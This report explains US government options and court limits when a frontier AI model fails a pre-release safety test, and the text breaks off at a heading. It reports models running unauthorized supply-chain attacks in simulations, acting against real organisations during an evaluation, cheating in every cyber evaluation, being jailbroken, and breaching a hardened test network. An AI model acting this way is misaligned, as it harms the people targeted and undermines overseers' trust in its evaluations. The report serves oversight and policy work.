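# What the US government can do when an AI model fails a safety test, and how courts limit it

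## Pre-release tests and what the law attaches to a bad result

In pre-release testing, a developer, government body or third party evaluates an AI model before the public can use it. Testers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of their work examines how a model could help an attacker, for example by finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. A model fails a test when it shows a dangerous capability, or has safeguards that users can bypass, to a degree the tester considers unacceptable. US law has no general definition of a failed test.

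Federal law does not attach any automatic consequence to a failed test. No federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing, to pass, or to hold back a model that does badly, and no agency has a general power to block a release. An official who wants to stop a release has to ask the developer, interpret an existing law broadly enough to cover it, or use the government's power as a buyer.

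That is still the position in December 2026, though the evidence is a series of voluntary measures and unpassed bills, not a new official statement. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified mandatory pre-release evaluation only in proposed legislation. In September, President Trump announced a safety pact with the leading companies, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes as voluntary. In October, two federal cybersecurity agencies issued guidance that recommends independent testing but is also voluntary, according to Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In November, the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described an industry "largely entrusted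 to police itself". A task force under the director of national intelligence has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, so its findings are due in early 2027.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves and decide what counts as too dangerous. OpenAI, for instance, rates its models against its own thresholds. When it gave its GPT-6 Astra model the top rating for cyber capability, "Critical", it said that the rating required additional safeguards before release, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI set that requirement and can change it. Private firms also test models. The security company Irregular, for example, ran GPT-6 Astra through its own hacking challenges.

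The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main tester of commercial AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI was recently officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work use the old name.

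Developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI evaluates models before their public release and may continue testing afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure the models' capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST mentioned information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements"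 as responses to a bad result, but announced no right to delay a launch.

The center doing this work is small. Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, with no guaranteed minimum. NIST has asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The Associated Press put the center's current funding at about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center has also lost staff and leaders. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

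CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the move to bring the center more prominence and money. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center more secure, but permanence would not by itself give it the power to block a release.

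The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, has also helped judge models' hacking ability since June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a British government department, tests many of the same American models, also by voluntary arrangement. It has worked with CAISI, most recently on the Chinese model Kimi K3. The best-documented government findings about American models now come from AISI, which still publishes its research, because CAISI has stopped publishing its own.

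### A dangerous capability: the Zero Energy result

Safety tests can reveal three kinds of problems. A model may be able to do something dangerous, its safeguards may fail, or it may act against the wishes of the people running it. These problems overlap, but a developer will respond to each one differently.

AISI published an example of a dangerous capability on December 1, 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network on which testers can practise attacks. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in and had stronger security controls than an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that building and securing the range took five months and that Britain's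 National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models.

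Few findings about hacking ability could be more serious, but this one changed nobody's legal position. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model about a week later with the "Critical" rating, and AISI published its account roughly two weeks after that. AISI is a foreign research body with no authority over an American company's release. Federal law would have given CAISI no authority over the release either, even if it had run the same test and got the same results.

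OpenAI also had a reasonable defense for not delaying the launch. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. The test network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A test with safeguards off is a good guide to what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or after defeating its protections, but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with it. An official and a developer could therefore accept all the study's results and still disagree about whether the model had failed.

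Whether a model has reached a risk threshold is also open to dispute. OpenAI defines "Critical" as the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Both "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule the level out. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* could support either side. On Irregular's test of real software and hardware, success on the challenges it ranks as hard rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, which looks alarming. But a company's lawyers would point out that neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

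A model's score depends on choices that testers make. AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use in a test changes its measured capability, so a model might stay under a threshold with a low cap and cross it with a higher one. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which gives anyone who dislikes a score a reason to question it.

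### Safeguards that give way, and models that misbehave

When testers get past a safeguard, the developer can no longer reply that the safeguards were off, and the dispute is then about how much effort the bypass took and what the model produced. Users call this kind of bypass a jailbreak, which means wording or arranging requests so that the model helps with something it should refuse. OpenAI reported that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

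Whether a 91.5% refusal rate is a pass depends on the attacker. Someone who made ten independent attempts at that rate would get at least one through about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. Still, an average refusal rate is a poor measure of how well safeguards hold up against a persistent attacker. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. If skilled testers can nearly always find a way to bypass safeguards, a bypass alone cannot be the standard for failure. Someone has to decide how difficult a bypass must be for a model to pass, and no federal law specifies who.

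Misaligned behavior, in which a model acts against its instructions or its users' intentions, is the hardest kind of result to treat as a failed test, because it concerns what a model tends to do, and that varies with the setting. In AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, without permission. It created fake identities and pushed bad code into imitation open-source projects in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. No real systems were involved. OpenAI had described the model as excelling at "respecting task boundaries". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts that claim with the scope violations found in independent tests. A developer can answer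 that a model may behave differently in a simulation than in real use, but it cannot dismiss all such findings as artificial, because AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations.

For all three sorts of result, the government often cannot show its evidence, because working attack code is dangerous to publish and some tests are classified. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The developer may therefore have to trust an official's account of how bad a finding is, and the public may have to rely on what the developer says about it.

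### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it binds private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a year and a half after rescinding President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers testing, takes up less than a page.

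Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. CAISI, the office with the testing agreements, is not named.

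These agencies had 60 days to create two things, one of which is a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order itself doesn't set that threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

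The other is a voluntary framework, still unpublished, under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and can give the government access for "up to 30 days". IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, noted that an earlier, unsigned draft had 90 days. This access comes before the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public launch can come later still, so the wait for the open market can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The wait can also be much shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer that offers three days, or none, breaks no rule.

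Section 3 has no provision for a bad test result. Officials may share their assessments with the developer and help choose the partners who get the model early. The reasoning seems to be that a model good at attack is also good at defense, so hospitals, banks and utilities should have it first. That is sensible, but it depends on the developer being willing to give early access. The Congressional Research Service listed several possible weaknesses, including that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger.

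Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. Fenwick reads this as barring the government from making the review compulsory, but the wording is somewhat narrower. It only rules out Section 3 as a source of such power, and a later clause preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. An official who wants to stop a release therefore cannot cite the order, but could still rely on a statute that allows it. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer under pressure could not sue on the disclaimer alone.

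### The ten-day case

Suppose an American developer is ten days from releasing a new frontier model. It will sell access over the internet to customers in the US and abroad, including federal agencies. Government testers, working under a voluntary agreement, get past the model's safeguards and obtain working attack code from it. They consider this unacceptable and want the release delayed until the developer fixes the problem.

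The developer disputes how serious the finding is. Its engineers say that the bypass took experts who knew what they were looking for, that existing models can produce similar code, and that account monitoring would catch a real attacker. The testers doubt all three claims but cannot publish the code to prove their point. The company has customers waiting and refuses to delay the release.

The testing agreement gives the officials no right to insist. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director could designate the model as covered that same day, but that would give the developer no new obligations to the government. Unless the officials can change the company's mind or find the power in another law, the model goes on sale in ten days.

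## How courts decide whether an order or guideline can be enforced

With ten days left, officials would probably start with a document, such as a guideline, a letter to the company or an order for the president to sign. If the developer ignored it and the dispute reached court, the judge would first ask whether the document binds the company at all. If it does, the judge would ask whether a statute gives the agency the power it is using and, where that power is very large, whether Congress granted it clearly enough. The government can lose on any of these points even if it is right about the danger.

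### Is the document binding?

Statutes and legislative rules, which are regulations with the force of law, bind everyone they cover. An agency can issue a legislative rule only if Congress has given it power to make rules. It must usually publish a proposal first, take public comments and answer the important ones. These requirements come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their actions.

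A guideline is an agency's statement of what it recommends or how it reads the law. Agencies can write and change guidelines quickly because they don't have to ask for comments, but guidelines do not have the force of law. To win a case, an agency has to prove that a company broke a statute or a legislative rule, not just that it departed from a guideline. Some official AI documents carry even less weight. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework of March 2026 is a four-page set of recommendations to Congress with no "independent legal force", according to Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy?* (2026).

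The leading case on when an executive order can bind a private company is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because he believed a coming strike would cut off weapons production. No statute authorized the seizure. Truman relied on his own powers as president and commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3.

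Judges still use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in his concurring opinion. It sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and courts will usually uphold him.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has to rely on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result depends heavily on the circumstances.
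- **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** The president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress, which had passed laws providing other ways to take over property and handle strikes.

An order to hold back an AI model would most likely fall in the zone of twilight, where the president's legal position would be weak. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, so the president's lawyers would have to argue from national security, as Truman's did during a war. The developer might argue that Congress has opposed mandatory testing, because lawmakers have considered bills to require it and passed none. Courts give little weight to bills that did not pass, so this argument is weaker than the steel companies' argument was.

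President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, for authority to require testing. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the defense production, emergency powers or communications laws would let the current president make testing compulsory, and concluded that none clearly would. President Trump could replace Executive Order 14409 with one that dropped its disclaimer about mandatory licensing, but he would still need legal authority for any mandate.

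#### Guidelines that agencies treat as law

Agencies sometimes call a document a guideline and then treat it as mandatory, so judges check whether its wording is mandatory ("must", "may not"), whether officials remain free to decide a particular case differently, and whether the agency brings or threatens enforcement based on the document alone. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on monitoring air pollution because officials were treating it as binding.

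An older case from the same court, *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), is closer to a failed safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set "action levels" for contaminants in food, including 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a mold toxin, in corn. The court found that the FDA had treated these levels as binding, which made them legislative rules. They were invalid because the agency had not asked for public comment, as the law required for such rules. A developer could challenge a government pass mark for AI models in the same way. The FDA could still enforce the statute banning adulterated food by proving in court that a particular shipment was adulterated. CAISI would have no similar option, because no statute bans dangerous AI models.

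An agency also cannot reliably avoid rulemaking by announcing general policy in a single case. In spring 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the National Labor Relations Board's attempt to do this, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up*. One judge wrote that the practice would deprive the public of its right to take part in rulemaking. The decision depended partly on the labor board's own statute, so it does not automatically apply to the Commerce Department. But a court might also reject an official's attempt to set a release standard for the whole industry through a case against one developer.

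The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 raises the same issue, which is harder to judge here because outsiders cannot read the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized it in August 2026 but had not released it by September. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes a de facto licensing system but says it is unclear which models are covered.

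If officials do make participation a condition of release, calling it "voluntary" will not protect them in court. The APA also stops an agency from using an unpublished general policy against someone who had no actual notice of its terms, but this may not help a developer that has taken part in the framework and seen its terms. The bigger, practical obstacle is that a judge needs a dispute to rule on, and there is none if a company quietly does what officials want.

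#### How a guideline gains force

An agency can turn a guideline into binding law by adopting its contents as a legislative rule, if it has the power and follows the procedure.

The government can also put the guideline into a contract. The company then has to comply because it agreed to, but only within the contract's terms. Such a clause would most obviously go in a federal purchasing contract, but a testing agreement could contain one too. The agreement signed by the developer in the ten-day case did not require it to wait for good results. If it had, officials would have a contract claim.

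A company can also give a guideline legal force by publicly promising to follow it, since breaking the promise may count as deceiving customers under consumer protection law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If the developer had announced that it would never release a model whose safeguards testers could bypass, releasing such a model could expose it to a deception claim.

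### Does a statute give the power?

Even if an agency has a document that could bind the company, such as a rule issued after public comment, the court must still decide whether the underlying statute authorizes what the agency did. Judges used to defer heavily to agencies on this question.

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) helped agencies defend their interpretations of statutes in court. The Clean Air Act put strict conditions on any new "stationary source" of pollution, and the EPA had decided that a whole factory could count as one source. A company could then add polluting equipment without a new permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this reading and set out a two-step test. If Congress had clearly settled the question, judges followed Congress. If the statute was ambiguous, they accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency,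 even one they would not have chosen themselves.

The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the single best reading of a statute for themselves. Gluck points out in *A year after Loper Bright* that this also fixes the statute's meaning. Under *Chevron*, the meaning of an ambiguous law could change from one president to the next.

The change makes it much harder for officials to stretch an old law to cover AI. Ten years ago, they needed only a reasonable argument that a broad term in a commerce or security statute covered the release of a model. Courts now require the best argument and give the developer's lawyers an equal hearing.

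#### What survives from the old system

Interpretations that courts approved under *Chevron* mostly remain precedent. This has little effect on AI regulation, because no court had approved a power to block model releases.

Express grants of discretion matter much more. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress wanted the agency to decide. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) lists the three situations that the *Loper Bright* majority identified: Congress may tell an agency to define a term, tell it to fill in the details of a program, or use flexible wording such as "appropriate and necessary". The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of the grant and used "reasoned decisionmaking" (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*). According to a speaker at a panel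 covered by Thomson Reuters, a general power to make rules is not enough by itself, and the statute has to give the agency some actual discretion.

Judges may also find an agency's view persuasive, though it never binds them. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight they give it, known as *Skidmore* respect, depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. The view is most useful when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

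This would help CAISI defend its test findings, but not a claim that the Commerce Department can stop a product from going on sale. CAISI's testers know far more than a judge about whether a jailbreak is serious, so a court might well accept their account of what the model did. But they have no special knowledge of whether Congress gave the department that power.

#### What lower courts have done since

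Goodwin and Holm examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They counted a win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. Agencies won 57% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely depending on how the court resolved the case.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
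|---|---|---|
| Earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading and used *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without *Skidmore* factors | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Some of this pattern is nearly circular. A judge who finds that Congress gave the agency discretion has almost decided the case, and a judge who thinks the agency is plainly wrong will tend to call the statute unambiguous. A lawyer therefore can't conclude from these figures that a better argument would raise the odds from 21% to 89%. The figures are more useful to someone drafting a statute, because they suggest that courts respect discretion when they find that Congress has granted it.

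People disagree about whether 57% is low. An earlier study by two legal scholars put the rate under *Chevron* at 77.4%, so it has fallen. The Center for Progressive Reform, which published Goodwin and Holm's study, generally favors stronger regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which wants courts to police agencies more strictly, responded to the same numbers with *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). Government lawyers have sounded fairly relaxed. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports that one told a January 2026 audience that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' interpretations. All of them could be right, because the rate has dropped clearly but is still above half.

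Courts have been least consistent about *Skidmore*. Craig (2025) saw lower courts already disagreeing about how *Loper Bright* had affected it. Gluck found divided opinions in two federal appeals courts on whether it survives, while nearly every other circuit had cited it with approval. The Supreme Court cited it nine times in *Loper Bright* and then did not name it for a year, although several of its opinions treated an agency's long-held view as a sign that the Court had read the law correctly. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* notes that the confusion lets lawyers argue for whichever version of *Skidmore* suits their client.

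Consistency counts in an agency's favor, and a few courts have held a change of position against an agency. This would probably help the developer in the ten-day case, because the Commerce Department has presented its AI testing as voluntary since the first agreements in 2024, and a sudden announcement that developers must pass would reverse that position.

### Is the claim too large for the text?

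Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, so a court can rule against the agency even if its reading of the statute is plausible.

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to set pollution limits for power plants using the "best system of emission reduction". The Obama administration had treated a nationwide shift from coal to cleaner sources of power as such a "system". The dictionary definition of the word allowed that reading, but six justices thought it very unlikely that Congress had given the EPA a decision of that size in such vague words, in a little-used part of the statute, after repeatedly declining to pass a similar program itself.

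The Court took the same approach in other cases, ruling that a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not let the government impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people, and that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let it cancel $430 billion in debt.

#### The 2026 tariff decision

The latest major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump used the act to put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

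The six justices agreed that the ordinary meaning of the act's text does not let the president impose tariffs. The act lists many things a president may do, and taxing imports is not among them. Congress uses words like "duty" when it wants to allow tariffs, and the government could not find another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Justice Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the key provision and found that, besides the disputed one, none would let the president raise revenue.

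The six justices in the majority did not agree about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts relied on it, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Roberts stressed that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century, and that the government itself said trillions of dollars were at stake. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have upheld the tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes this as a split into three camps.

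In a purely domestic case, the government should expect six justices to accept the doctrine, and the other three may well rule against the government on the text alone. The doctrine won only three votes in the tariff case, the biggest yet, but all three dissenters had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. In the tariff case, they argued that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs and that Congress had been clear enough anyway.

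#### How clear Congress has to be

Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about the purpose of the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's place in the Constitution, so a president who claims a major power loses unless Congress clearly granted it. Barrett treats it as common sense about how to read a statute. In her view, a reasonable reader would not expect Congress to hand over a major decision in passing, but "less obvious" clues in a statute can show that it did. She objects to judges rejecting the most natural reading of a law because they would rather Congress made the decision.

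Barrett seems to have more support. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Roberts quoted her earlier opinion on the subject three times, and every justice except Gorsuch may share her approach.

The disagreement could decide a future AI case. A statute might require developers to submit frontier models for testing, set a waiting period and impose fines for releasing a model early, without expressly saying that an agency can prohibit a release. Under Barrett's approach, a court might infer that power from the waiting period and the fines, while under Gorsuch's it could reject the power because the statute doesn't expressly grant it.

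#### Is blocking a model a major question?

The government would argue that it is claiming only a small power, to delay one company's model until the developer fixes the problem. It would add that much of the tariff decision is about taxation. Roberts wrote that the doctrine applies "with particular force" when Congress's power of the purse is at stake, and delaying a model raises no money.

The developer would answer that the size of the power matters more than the size of this use. If the Commerce Department can stop this release, it can stop any release, and it has become the licensing authority for an entire industry. No statute mentions such a role. The closest precedent for it is the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, which relied on export controls. The developer's argument looks like the better one, because in the tariff case Roberts weighed the authority the president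 had asserted, including tariffs he might impose later. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, but they also conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that, under the doctrine and other principles of administrative law, Congress would have to pass a new statute first.

#### Does national security change the answer?

The government's best chance of avoiding the doctrine is to argue that the case concerns national security. Justice Kavanaugh suggested such an exception in a 2025 concurrence and developed it at length in his tariff dissent.

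Kavanaugh argued that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute and had good reason not to, because Congress deliberately writes these laws broadly to cover threats it cannot predict, and the president has his own constitutional powers over foreign affairs. In 1976, for example, the Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that referred only to adjusting imports. In 2004 it accepted that a law authorizing "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks allowed the military to detain an American citizen captured with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. Kavanaugh added that if Congress thinks it has given away too much power, it can use its control of funding to take some back.

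Roberts replied that an emergency does not make vague words clearer. He quoted Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act are still in force, including one that began with the Iranian hostage crisis. He accepted that presidents have some independent powers in foreign affairs and that Congress often means to give them flexibility there. But the Constitution gives the power to impose tariffs to Congress alone, so he saw no reason to relax the doctrine for tariffs. He did not decide how it applies to other foreign affairs powers.

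The government could still argue for an exception to the doctrine. Three justices favor one, and according to Kavanaugh, Gorsuch would also set the doctrine aside where the president has inherent constitutional power. An order that kept foreign customers from using the model might qualify.

An order that stopped an American company from selling to Americans would be much harder to fit within the foreign affairs exception. Kavanaugh supported his claim that the tariffs were a foreign affairs matter by noting that they did not apply to goods made in America. In *Youngstown*, Truman lost even though the steel mills were vital to national security during a war. The government would argue that attack code crosses borders in seconds and that hostile states would be among the first to use it. This is true, but almost any powerful technology could help a foreign enemy, and an exception that wide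 would leave little of the doctrine.

Even with a complete exception, the government would still need a statute whose words cover the release of a model. Kavanaugh argues that courts should read foreign affairs statutes "as written".

#### Could Congress hand over this power?

A law that let an agency block AI models under a stated safety standard would very likely survive a nondelegation challenge. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever it delegates power to, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for violating this rule since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to make the test stricter and upheld the system by which the Federal Communications Commission makes telecom companies pay for wider access to phone and internet services.

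### The guideline in the ten-day case

Suppose CAISI publishes a guideline under which developers "may not release" a frontier model that has failed a government test. The Commerce Department sends a copy to a developer whose model failed, with a letter threatening penalties if the company releases the model.

If the department tells the court that the guideline is only advice, the developer can ignore it, but if the department insists that it is binding, the developer will reply that it is a legislative rule issued without public comment. The guideline's wording is mandatory, and the letter makes clear that officials are treating it as binding.

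The department can answer the procedural objection because the APA lets agencies skip public comment for good cause and exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Working attack code and a launch date ten days away are reasonable grounds for claiming urgency. A judge might accept that claim, and the department could reissue the guideline as an emergency rule.

CAISI would then lose because it lacks the legal authority. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to support technical standards and guidelines for AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing its risks. Those provisions give NIST wide discretion over what to recommend but no power to forbid anything. A court would probably find the text unambiguous, and agencies are most likely to lose when the text they rely on is unambiguous. If the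 court did find it ambiguous, CAISI would still have to overcome the major questions doctrine.

None of this depends on whether the testers are right about the model, so the developer could win even if it admitted that the jailbreak worked, that the code was dangerous and that waiting would be wise.

Officials might try to rescue the guideline in several ways, and most of them would fix the wrong problem.

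| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| CAISI takes public comments and reissues the guideline as a rule | Fixes the procedure, but CAISI still lacks the power |
| The president orders developers to comply | Binds federal officials, but not the developer |
| The developer agrees to a contract term that requires it to wait | Binds this developer, within the terms of the contract |
| Congress gives CAISI a general power to make rules about AI testing | Supports rules on testing and reporting, but leaves the power to block a release in doubt |
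| Congress expressly lets the Commerce Department prohibit a release after a failed test | Supplies the missing power |

A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give CAISI general authority to make rules, according to the law firm Haug Partners. It would also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits. CAISI would then have far more authority than it has now. But if the final text did not mention stopping a release, a developer could argue that Congress had chosen disclosure and audits instead.

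Congress could put the department in a much stronger position with a single sentence, such as "The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit the release of a frontier model for up to 60 days if the Secretary determines that it has failed a test under this section."

The words "may prohibit the release" state the power explicitly, which should satisfy even Gorsuch. "The Secretary determines" gives the department discretion, so a court would check whether it had acted reasonably instead of deciding the matter itself. The 60-day limit would also help show that Congress meant to grant the power. Roberts noted that when Congress has delegated tariff powers, it has attached caps, deadlines and procedures. The statute would also have to define a failed test, to guide the department and give judges a standard for reviewing its decision.

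With that law in force, the court would have to consider the engineers' objections to the test itself, and the department would have to show that it had reasonable grounds to reject them.

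## Asking the developer to delay, limit or fix the model

Officials can always ask a developer to hold a model back. They can do so without a statute or public comment, and if the company agrees, nobody has to decide whether the government could have forced it to.

### What officials can ask for

The most obvious request is for a delay. A delay improves safety only if the developer uses the time to fix the model or the owners of vulnerable systems use it to prepare. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier suggested that developers let CAISI test their models two or three weeks before general release, so that the government could share what it learned while there was still time to act.

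Officials can also ask the developer to release the model to trusted partners first. Anthropic did this on its own initiative in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Early access helps only the defenders who get it, and small businesses and local governments, which are often the worst defended, are unlikely to be included.

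If the problem is a weak safeguard, officials may get further by asking the developer to strengthen it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes filters that check the model's answers as it writes them. When a filter detects possible misuse, the system can pause while a larger model checks the whole conversation and either releases or withholds the answer. A developer can usually tighten such a filter faster than it can retrain the model. It can also withhold the riskiest functions and sell the rest. OpenAI did that with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

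After any fix, officials should ask for a retest. Repeating the original attack shows only whether the developer has blocked it, so testers also need time to look for new attacks.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

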